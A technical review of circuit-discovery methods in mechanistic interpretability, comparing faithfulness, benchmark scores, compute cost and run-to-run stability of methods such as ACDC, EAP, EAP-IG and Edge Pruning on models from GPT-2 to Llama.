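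Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the IOI circuit, which was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme percentages probably come more from dividing by a very small logit difference than from a failure of the circuit, but that explanation is less convincing for the wide range in the middle. The circuit also did better on sentences that named the subject first.

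They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. It would also help to report the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose the same answer, and to report errors in logits, which don't grow when the model's own preference is weak.

### Ablations chosen to break the circuit

Even a test on every prompt usually ablates everything outside the circuit in one fixed way, so it can miss discarded components whose effects cancel out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a much stricter test, which searches for the combination of discarded components that does the most damage when removed.

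The researchers split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple subcomponents, then searched for the ones that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The search kept six subcomponents when they only had to work with all the others removed, and 150 when they also had to work under random and adversarial removal of the others. The adversary can remove each discarded subcomponent fully, partly or not at all, and uses gradients to find the combination that most reduces the probability of "her".

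| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small graph gives a higher probability than the full model and its two paths are easy to interpret, so it does very well in the first two tests. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". These are also the strongest paths in the large graph. But the small graph leaves out the parts that stop the model from predicting something else, and random removal didn't expose this. The researchers built a third graph, with 14 subcomponents, to withstand only random removal, and it also failed against the adversary.

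The researchers suspect that most published circuits have the same weakness, because the usual methods ablate everything outside the circuit in only one way. This is plausible, but their example uses parts of weight matrices in a four-layer model, so a circuit of attention heads might not grow 25-fold.

The test can also be too strict. An adversarial search can combine tiny side effects of unrelated components into a large error, even if that combination would never occur in practice. The result also depends on how thorough the search is, and here it ran for only four optimisation steps. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might actually perform when studying or editing the model. For example, a circuit meant to guide an edit to some of the discarded components should at least still work when those components are removed and the other discarded ones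 stay in place.

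## Accuracy and cost on shared tasks

Most papers that introduce an extraction method test it with their own prompts, ablations and circuit sizes, so their results are hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to set these choices in advance. It lets us compare a single-pass method with the interventional ones on the same tasks, although the comparison is less even than it appears from the scores.

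### Tasks, models and the two scores

The part of MIB that concerns circuits has four tasks:

- **IOI**, with sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- **Arithmetic**, with questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- **Colour questions**, which state a fact ("A box is brown") and ask for it back as a choice between four lettered options.
- **ARC**, a set of real multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, in an easy and a challenge version.

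The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Looking for a circuit only makes sense if the model can do the task. GPT-2 Small is therefore included only for IOI, since it gets 6 percent of the colour questions right.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. For IOI, a third name replaces the second "John", and for arithmetic, the numbers change. A method ranks all the edges, and MIB cuts the ranking at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's edges. It then measures the faithfulness f of each circuit, where 0 means no better than the fully ablated model and 1 means the same logit difference as the intact one. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

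CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A method scores well on CPR by finding the parts that help the model give the right answer. To score well on CMD, it has to find circuits that behave like the model, including the parts that make the right answer less likely.

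Randomly chosen edges give a baseline for these numbers. Even half of a model's edges, picked at random, usually do nothing useful, so f stays near 0 until 50 percent of the edges are included, then climbs to 1 for the complete model. That gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random edges score in MIB.

Small circuits hardly affect either score. If f is 0 for every circuit with up to 2 percent of the edges and 1 for every circuit with 5 percent or more, the CMD is only 0.034. In GPT-2 Small, such a method would fail completely at every tested size up to about 650 edges, and most circuits that people have interpreted are smaller than that.

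### Results

The table gives the CMD for seven of MIB's eleven combinations of task and model. The learned mask is uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over all edges much as Edge Pruning does. A dash means the method took more than a week or did not fit in memory.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
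| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | **0.01** | 0.01 | **0.07** | **0.11** |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | **0.02** | **0.04** | **0.01** | **0.00** | 0.08 | **0.11** |
| Exact edge patching | **0.02** | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.36 | – |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.20 | – |

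The gradient methods perform best in almost every comparison, and EAP-IG has the best average. It beats plain EAP by a large margin only on IOI in Qwen. The two are close on the other tasks, and EAP is slightly better on the ARC challenge questions (0.18 against 0.22, where lower is better).

Information flow routes, the only method here that uses neither gradients nor interventions, do much worse. They beat random edges in eight of the eleven combinations, though by only 0.02 or 0.03 in two of them, and do worse than random for IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. One combination has a CMD of 0.83 and a CPR of only 0.09. Including useless edges is unlikely to explain that CMD, because they leave f at 0 and give about 0.75. Some of the circuits must therefore have favoured the wrong answer even more than the fully ablated model did.

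Arithmetic is the exception, at 0.22 compared with 0.75 for random edges. Mueller and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that the arithmetic counterfactual changes both numbers, so nearly everything the model computes from them changes too. An edge that carries a lot is then likely to matter for the contrast. The IOI counterfactual changes only one name, so most of what the heads move stays the same.

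Circuits built from whole nodes also score badly. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a method that ranks nodes quickly reaches the limit on edges. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the node version of EAP scores 0.38 and the edge version scores 0.03, where lower is better.

Mueller and colleagues also kept a private test set, in which the IOI sentences use new names and objects. Most scores barely changed. On GPT-2 Small, information flow routes scored 0.43, compared with 0.42 on the public set, and EAP-IG stayed at 0.03. Scores were less stable on the ARC challenge questions, where EAP-IG's CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31.

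### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness is an indirect test, because nobody knows the true circuits of these four models. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a fifth model, following the earlier InterpBench project. They trained a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, to do IOI using a circuit they had specified in advance. They could then use the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the rest.

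| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| Random edges | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | **0.81** |

The last method averages the gradient along a series of blended activations, one layer at a time, instead of blending the input embeddings.

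Surprisingly, exact edge patching comes last, even though it measures the true effect of removing each edge. Its score of 0.28 means that an edge from the circuit outranks an edge from outside it only 28 percent of the time. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it tests each edge alone, which can give the wrong answer when edges work together or replace one another.

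Both problems are real, but they don't fully explain the result. A small sample makes a ranking noisier, which should pull the score towards 0.5, not below it. EAP also scores each edge alone, yet it gets 0.73 by approximating the quantity that exact patching measures. Something more systematic probably went wrong in this model. I would not conclude from one small network that exact patching is generally worse than its approximation, especially since exact patching has the best score for IOI in GPT-2 Small. But the weak results in Qwen suggest that computing each edge's effect exactly helps less than one might expect.

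### Fairness to the single-pass method

Information flow routes match EAP-IG on the known circuit but score much worse on CMD. Two features of the comparison may explain part of this gap.

Ferrando and Voita designed their method for the attention graph of one prompt, with a node for each token position. MIB requires a ranking of edges between components, so Mueller and colleagues had to adapt the method. Their version scores an edge from component u to component v by how close u's output is to v's whole input, as a share of the total for v. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so u's edge gets the same score whichever head in that layer it enters. For example, an S-Inhibition Head's edge to a Name Mover gets the same score as its edge to an idle head in the same layer. The original method does not have this problem in the same form, because it scores what each head moved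 from each position.

The test also uses counterfactual ablations, which the single-pass method does not use, and this mismatch can make a large difference. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with mean ablation but still tested the circuits with counterfactual ablation, its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small rose from 0.03 to 0.29, which is closer to the 0.42 of the information flow routes than to EAP's normal score. EAP with mean ablation did better than normal EAP on the known circuit, where the test involves no ablation.

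This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, however. On IOI in Llama-3.1, EAP with mean ablation still gets 0.04, against 0.83 for information flow routes, and EAP does better in all eleven combinations. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the information each method uses. EAP starts from the gradient of the logit difference, so its scores take into account which two answers are being compared. Information flow routes measure what contributed to a vector, regardless of how the model later used that vector.

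So the benchmark provides good reason not to use this score to pick a component circuit for a chosen contrast. But the method was meant to find the routes for a single sentence, and the benchmark provides much less evidence about whether those routes are accurate.

### Choosing edges from the scores

The same edge scores can give quite different circuits depending on how one ranks them. For CPR, MIB takes the edges with the highest scores, so edges that hurt the right answer come last, while for CMD it takes those with the largest absolute scores.

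EAP on Llama's arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Its CMD is 0.01, so the area under the curve used for CMD must be about 0.99. Its reported CPR, from the same edge scores, is 0.55. MIB's selection rule for CPR therefore produced a lower CPR than its rule for CMD would have.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, worked on this step alone. They kept EAP-IG's scores and tried three changes:

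1. Recalculate the scores on ten random resamples of the data, and drop edges whose sign is uncertain.
2. Reserve a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, then fill the rest by size. With 100 edges and a share of 0.6, the 60 most positive edges go in first.
3. Replace the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

The first change improved CPR but often worsened CMD. On validation data for IOI in Qwen, it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. The second almost halved CMD for GPT-2 Small, from 0.041 to 0.022, but the best share varied from task to task. Integer programming found sets with much higher total scores than greedy search did, yet the circuits were hardly more faithful, so better search does not help much if the scores are only roughly right.

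This work was one entry in a 2025 shared task that used MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores, then averaged the resulting scores with those of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. This combination had the highest CPR of the three entries, scoring 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. The path-based search of Brunello and colleagues did well on GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but less well on Qwen, with 0.57.

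The differences in CMD are mostly too small to rank the entries. The baseline scores in the shared-task tables also match those for MIB's public test set, while the entries ran on the private one, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between an entry and a baseline is weak evidence that either is better.

### Matryoshka Attribution's lead

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that their learned ranking, Matryoshka Attribution, was first on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of task and model, by 46 to 343 percent.

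The method's high CPR comes partly from its training objective, which maximises the logit difference that CPR measures. The objective doesn't explain all of it, because the method also beat two other kinds of mask that Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained on the same objective. But if the curve averages 5.6, its distance from 1 must average at least 4.6, so by CMD these circuits would be far worse than random edges. We can't tell from the leaderboard result how well the method would do if it were trained to match the model instead.

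Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for two reasons. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for failures at others. Second, although the tested sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, CPR measures the area on a linear one. Circuits with 10 to 100 percent of the edges therefore account for 90 percent of the range, and those with less than 1 percent of the edges account for under 1 percent.

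Their alternative, compactness, changes both. Let A(k) be the share of prompts on which the circuit of size k prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. Then

compactness = Σ_i (log k_{i+1} − log k_i) · (A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})) / 2, divided by log k_n − log k_1

where k_1 to k_n are the tested sizes in increasing order. With MIB's sizes, the circuits between 0.1 and 1 percent would now determine a third of the score. On this measure the lead mostly disappears. Matryoshka Attribution is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on whether the ranking covers neurons, heads or other parts. Sampling small circuits more often during training puts it ahead, at some cost in CPR.

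Compactness doesn't measure how strongly a circuit prefers the right answer, so a margin of 0.01 logits counts the same as a margin of 10. I still think it is more useful than CPR for the small circuits that people want to read, ideally alongside a CMD measured over the same small sizes.

### Passes through the model

The simplest way to compare how much compute methods use is to count passes. Manvi and Tajreen did this for their backward walk over the attention graph of GPT-2 Small. Extracting the edges takes one forward pass per prompt. Checking them against ten random sets brings the total to about 12, while patching every head once takes 145. On an ordinary processor, extraction was about a hundred times faster than patching the heads. With the check included, the saving is closer to a factor of 12.

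The table extends the count to other methods. P is the number of prompts, and the last column assumes P = 100. The two trained methods use a fixed number of examples regardless of P. I count two forward passes per example, one of them on the counterfactual.

| Method on GPT-2 Small | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward walk, unchecked | P | 0 | 100 |
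| Backward walk, checked | 12P | 0 | 1,200 |
| EAP | 2P | P | 300 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | about 7P | 5P | 1,200 |
| Patching every head | 145P | 0 | 14,500 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, edges | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Edge Pruning | 192,000 | 96,000 | 288,000 |
| ACDC or exact edge patching | about 32,500P | 0 | 3.25 million |

EAP, which takes the answer into account, needs only three passes, so the unchecked walk reduces compute by only about a factor of three. With its check, the walk takes more compute than EAP without one. The version of EAP-IG that averages over activations takes more compute than the version in the table because it repeats the five steps in every layer, for a total of 60 steps in GPT-2 Small and 160 in Llama-3.1.

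### Running times

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes on 50 IOI examples in 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes, about a hundred times as long. They did not rerun ACDC, so the hardware may have differed.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran three interventional methods on the same Nvidia H100 GPU, using IOI sentences from 30 templates. Every circuit kept 3.4 percent of GPT-2 Small's edges, or about 1,100. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and each method's running time.

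| Examples | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 3.47, 21 seconds | **0.25**, 46 minutes |
| 400 | 0.88, 11.3 hours | 3.66, 43 seconds | **0.22**, 49 minutes |
| 100,000 | – | 3.78, 3.4 hours | **0.20**, 51 minutes |

ACDC takes about 100 seconds per example, so 100,000 examples would take nearly four months. Edge Pruning always trains for 3,000 steps, so its running time hardly changes with the number of examples. EAP is faster than Edge Pruning up to roughly 25,000 examples, but there would be little reason to give it that many, since its circuits did not improve with more data.

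EAP takes 21 seconds for 200 examples. At that rate it would need about 5 seconds for 50, the same as Ferrando and Voita report for their routes. The machines may not be comparable, but it seems clear that the hundredfold saving in time is relative to ACDC, not to interventional methods in general.

EAP's accuracy here seems inconsistent with its near-perfect CMD on the same model and task. Picking one of the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, and both EAP and ACDC do worse. The two tests differ in their prompts and measures, but circuit size probably explains much of the contrast. Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits with 3.4 percent of the edges, while CMD mostly reflects circuits several times larger. A good score on MIB is therefore weak evidence that a method will find a good circuit of a thousand edges.

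### How cost grows with the model

For exact edge patching and ACDC, the cost is roughly

number of prompts × number of edges × cost of one forward pass

Doubling a model's layers at the same width doubles the compute per pass and roughly quadruples the number of edges, so ACDC's total compute grows about eightfold. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and 111 times as many parameters, so ACDC would need about 13,000 times as much compute. The 5.2 hours above would become almost eight years. This is an overestimate because large models use a GPU more efficiently, but no plausible correction would make ACDC practical at this size. In MIB, exact patching was already too slow for the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

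EAP needs the same number of passes for any model, but its compute still depends on the number of edges, because scoring an edge means multiplying two vectors at every token. Scoring every edge in GPT-2 Small takes about 25 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 120 million for a forward pass. In CodeLlama-13B it takes about 20 billion, more than the roughly 13 billion for a forward pass. Patching four million edges one by one would still take far more compute.

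Training learned masks involves a similar burden at every step, and keeping every component's output separate takes a lot of memory. Uniform gradient sampling did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models in MIB, even with one prompt at a time. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100s and 600 gigabytes of system memory for each Edge Pruning run, which took about 35 hours. That is about 1,120 GPU-hours for one circuit, roughly 1,500 times the 45 minutes or so that GPT-2 Small took on one GPU.

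To match Matryoshka Attribution's single ranking, Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained other masks separately at a range of sizes, which took about 50 times as much compute.

Single-pass methods scale well with model size but less well with prompt length, because the attention graph grows with the square of the number of tokens. The backward walk's score needs only two numbers per edge. The proximity score compares whole vectors, so for a 1,000-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, scoring all 72 million edges takes about 55 billion multiplications and subtractions, around half the computation of the forward pass. At 10,000 tokens, scoring would take a hundred times as many operations, far more than the forward pass. A search that scores only the nodes it visits avoids some of this computation.

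### Human preparation

For a short prompt in a small model, the single-pass methods save very little computation compared with EAP, but they avoid the work of writing counterfactuals. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues prepared 43 sentence templates and lists of 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and checked that every name was a single token in all four models. They then made eight counterfactuals for each sentence.

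This was possible because IOI sentences follow templates. ARC questions do not, so Mueller and colleagues could change only their format, such as the order of the options or their letter labels. Circuits found with such contrasts describe how a model selects an answer letter, but may leave out much of how it processes the science. Information flow routes require no contrast and work on any text.

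Learned masks take extra preparation because they have to be tuned. Bhaskar and colleagues chose a separate target for the node masks on each task after a few pilot runs. For uniform gradient sampling, Mueller and colleagues tried six strengths of the penalty that keeps the circuit small.

These figures exclude the time it takes to understand a circuit after finding it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that researchers have automated more and more of the search, but explaining what the components do still largely requires human analysis. For a circuit of a thousand edges, that analysis could easily take longer than any of the running times above.

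## Whether another run would find the same circuit

Even a full method such as ACDC usually returns a different set of edges when rerun on new prompts of the same kind. The two circuits may describe different mechanisms, or the same mechanism with different optional parts, and we can't tell which by comparing their edges.

### One function, many circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of a network with several correct circuits. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ ⊕ x₂ (XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ), and v₆ always gives 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal terms cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

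A circuit is faithful here if it gives the right output on every input when the other nodes are set to 0. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful. Five of these contain no unnecessary nodes: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The faithful circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no node in common.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a larger exercise of this kind, which Méloux and others carried out in 2025. They trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and listed every valid explanation of each network. The same network had several circuits with zero error, the same circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. This proves that the usual criteria can fail to pick out one circuit, even with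 unlimited data, though it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

### Why not take the smallest?

In the XOR example, asking for the smallest faithful circuit would give a single answer, v₁. In general there may be ties, and the smallest circuit is also hard to find. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit:

| Kind | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
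|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

A search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, would drop v₆ and then stop, because removing any one of the other five nodes changes the output. It would return all five, although one is enough.

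Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding a smallest sufficient circuit in a multilayer perceptron is NP-hard (*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, 2025). So unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The XOR example helps explain why. With many inputs, finding the fewest nodes whose XOR gives the right output is equivalent to a decoding problem for error-correcting codes that is also NP-hard.

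This result is about the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier than the networks in the proof, and a heuristic may often find a small circuit without proving it is the smallest. It also doesn't apply to weaker goals. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so if we remove parts in a fixed order, some removal must break faithfulness, and a binary search can locate such a removal. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, this takes about 15 checks, while finding a locally minimal circuit could take up to about a billion. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain thousands of useless edges, as long as one edge matters.

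### How much the scores vary

Some of the variation between runs is sampling noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of removing each edge in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

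Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still swap ranks. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. If the two vary independently, an average over 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time. A circuit selected from many edges with similar scores will therefore change with the sample of prompts, even if its strongest edges are stable.

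Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with an index of 0.8 share about 89 edges. When they resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the extraction, the average index across models and tasks was 0.561, or about 72 shared edges out of 100. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling the same data changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd, so these averages need some caution.

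Many of these circuits also worked badly. After resampling, they disagreed with the full model on 44 percent of prompts on average. In one comparison of settings on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. The low overlap shows that the method was unstable there, but it's poor evidence that the model has many good circuits.

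Better scores can remove some of the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replaced EAP-IG's equally weighted average with conductance, an older measure that follows how the activation actually changes. The circuits they extracted from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

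In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. Each prompt consists of five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again. The model has to predict the target word next, a task that induction heads perform. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a control condition with words sampled in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

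| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The overlaps are Jaccard indices, and the last column is relative to the full circuit. Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are also bigger. Someone who compared only one circuit per band could easily conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

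But most of the variation is unrelated to the bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two runs on the same band have an index of 0.385, so circuits of 100 edges would share about 56. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, its accuracy was between 99.0 and 101.7 percent of its accuracy on the original sample.

Each band's circuit also worked on the other bands. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the circuit's own band. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gains equal the full difference in accuracy between the common edges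 and the whole circuit. The researchers therefore probably added all of the circuit's remaining edges, which would make this a test of whether whole circuits transfer.

Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in the models above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five did much worse, which suggests that the models have interchangeable routes and that ACDC keeps different ones in different runs.

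In another test, which did not use the extracted circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

In Pythia-1.4B, however, circuits for rarer words had 92.1 percent accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words had only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. Circuits also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, on their own frequency band. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros. They take this as a sign that it was an artefact, but zero ablation left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare.

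### Nodes against edges

The same study measured how much a circuit's score improves when we keep every outgoing edge of its components rather than only those ACDC selected. For the edges found in all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from about 12 to about 97 percent. A node-level evaluation can therefore give a nearly perfect score to a circuit whose selected edges perform poorly on their own.

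The 85 points apply to this reduced set of edges. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88 percent, so they had much less room to improve. But keeping the extra edges would hide the difference between a working circuit and one missing most of its connections, which is usually what a researcher wants to find out.

### Could the test have found a real difference?

A test that could never find different mechanisms would have given the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying rule and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised one, so these models used different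 parts for each rule.

ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. More importantly, the circuits did not transfer between rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and accuracy across rules was 57.7 percent, against 50 percent for guessing.

This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, but the control was an easy case because its two mechanisms were almost entirely separate. The method might miss mechanisms that share most of their components. It also merges token positions, so two circuits could use the same edges at different positions and still appear to transfer perfectly.

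In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred broadly between frequency bands, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger. Both experiments used Pythia models and varied only word frequency, so other kinds of variation may give different results.

### Different prompts, different signals

Changing the structure of the prompt seems to change what the model computes. Franco and colleagues used ACC++, their method for tracing why heads attend, to extract a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. The prompts had 15 wordings and two orders of names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which were smaller and followed the wording.

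In GPT-2 Small, Name Mover 9.9 appears in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. In the earlier "Jack and Kelly" sentence, where the repeated name comes first, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When the answer comes first, as in "Justin and Daniel … Daniel", the same mark would point to the wrong name. The model instead uses more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

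This fits the results on word frequency. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the solution unchanged, so one mechanism can handle both, but reversing the names changes which clues identify the answer. A circuit averaged over both name orders would include head 9.9 but hide that it relies on different information in each. Comparing lists of edges can instead make arbitrary choices by the search look like differences in mechanism.

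Franco and colleagues did not test whether the signals from one cluster would work in the other. ACC++ also removes signals greedily, so it might consistently keep the same one of several redundant signals for each name order. The clusters are good evidence that the model's internal signals differ between name orders, but weaker evidence that each order requires a different mechanism.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, they found two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Their evidence is mostly about overlap, which Bayat Makou and colleagues showed can mislead. In one case, though, patching with a circuit from another prompt, chosen to favour plural verbs, made the model favour singular ones. More tests like this would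 make the argument much stronger.

### How to repeat an extraction

The simplest precaution is to extract the circuit at least three times, each on a fresh sample of prompts from the same template. Mixing templates at this stage could average away real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 points in their experiments. They suggest at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more.

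Voting can fail when edges are interchangeable. If each run keeps a different one of three such edges, a majority vote discards all three. The voted circuit therefore needs testing on new prompts, edge by edge, and if it does worse than the circuits it came from, the discarded edges need checking too.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. With ACDC, 100 resamples would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, since the 75 circuits took about 736. EAP and EAP-IG need almost no extra compute, because one can store each prompt's edge scores and resample those without running the model again.

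One way to compare two kinds of prompt is to extract a circuit for each and test both circuits on both kinds. The circuits should be compared with each other on the same prompts, since one kind of prompt may be harder. If they do equally well, their different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms. If only one transfers, the other may be too small, so the test is worth repeating with circuits of equal size. If each circuit works well on its own prompts but fails on the other kind, that is much better evidence that the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently.

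## Choosing a method and combining cheap with full ones

Someone who wants to know which heads to look at first needs much less evidence than someone who wants to rule out every other route through the model, so it helps to decide what to claim before choosing a method. The table lists five claims in rising order of the evidence they require, with the least demanding method and test that can support each.

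| Claim | Cheapest way to extract the subgraph | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information could have flowed here | Information flow routes, with one forward pass per prompt | No intervention, but every edge must run from a lower layer to a higher one |
| Breaking these edges hurts the behaviour | Information flow routes, or EAP if there is a counterfactual | Ablate the edges, and compare with random sets that hold as much attention |
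| These edges suffice for the behaviour | EAP-IG, or Edge Pruning if the circuit has to be small | Ablate everything else, on new prompts |
| Nothing important is missing | A circuit that suffices, plus a search for backups | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the model, for many choices of parts |
| This is how the model does it | Path patching, plus ACC++ to trace what directs attention | Predict what each connection carries, then change only that information |

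A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. If a model has two identical circuits, for example, either one is sufficient but neither is necessary. Researchers should therefore report each test's result separately.

Researchers can never be completely certain that a circuit includes every important part, because they can't test every combination of parts. It would be more accurate to say which parts they removed and how large an omission their test could have detected.

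### When one forward pass is enough

Single-pass methods are most useful for questions about many predictions at once. Ferrando and Voita, for example, calculated how much each attention head and MLP in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 contributed at every token of 1,000 ordinary sentences. Patching would have needed a counterfactual for every sentence and a separate forward pass for each of the 1,024 heads.

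For function words (such as "the"), the components that contributed most indicated the part of speech fairly accurately. The patterns for nouns and other content words were mostly mixed together. Some heads in the lower layers joined the pieces of a split word. They were among the most important heads in their layers when the current token was a later piece of a word, and unimportant otherwise.

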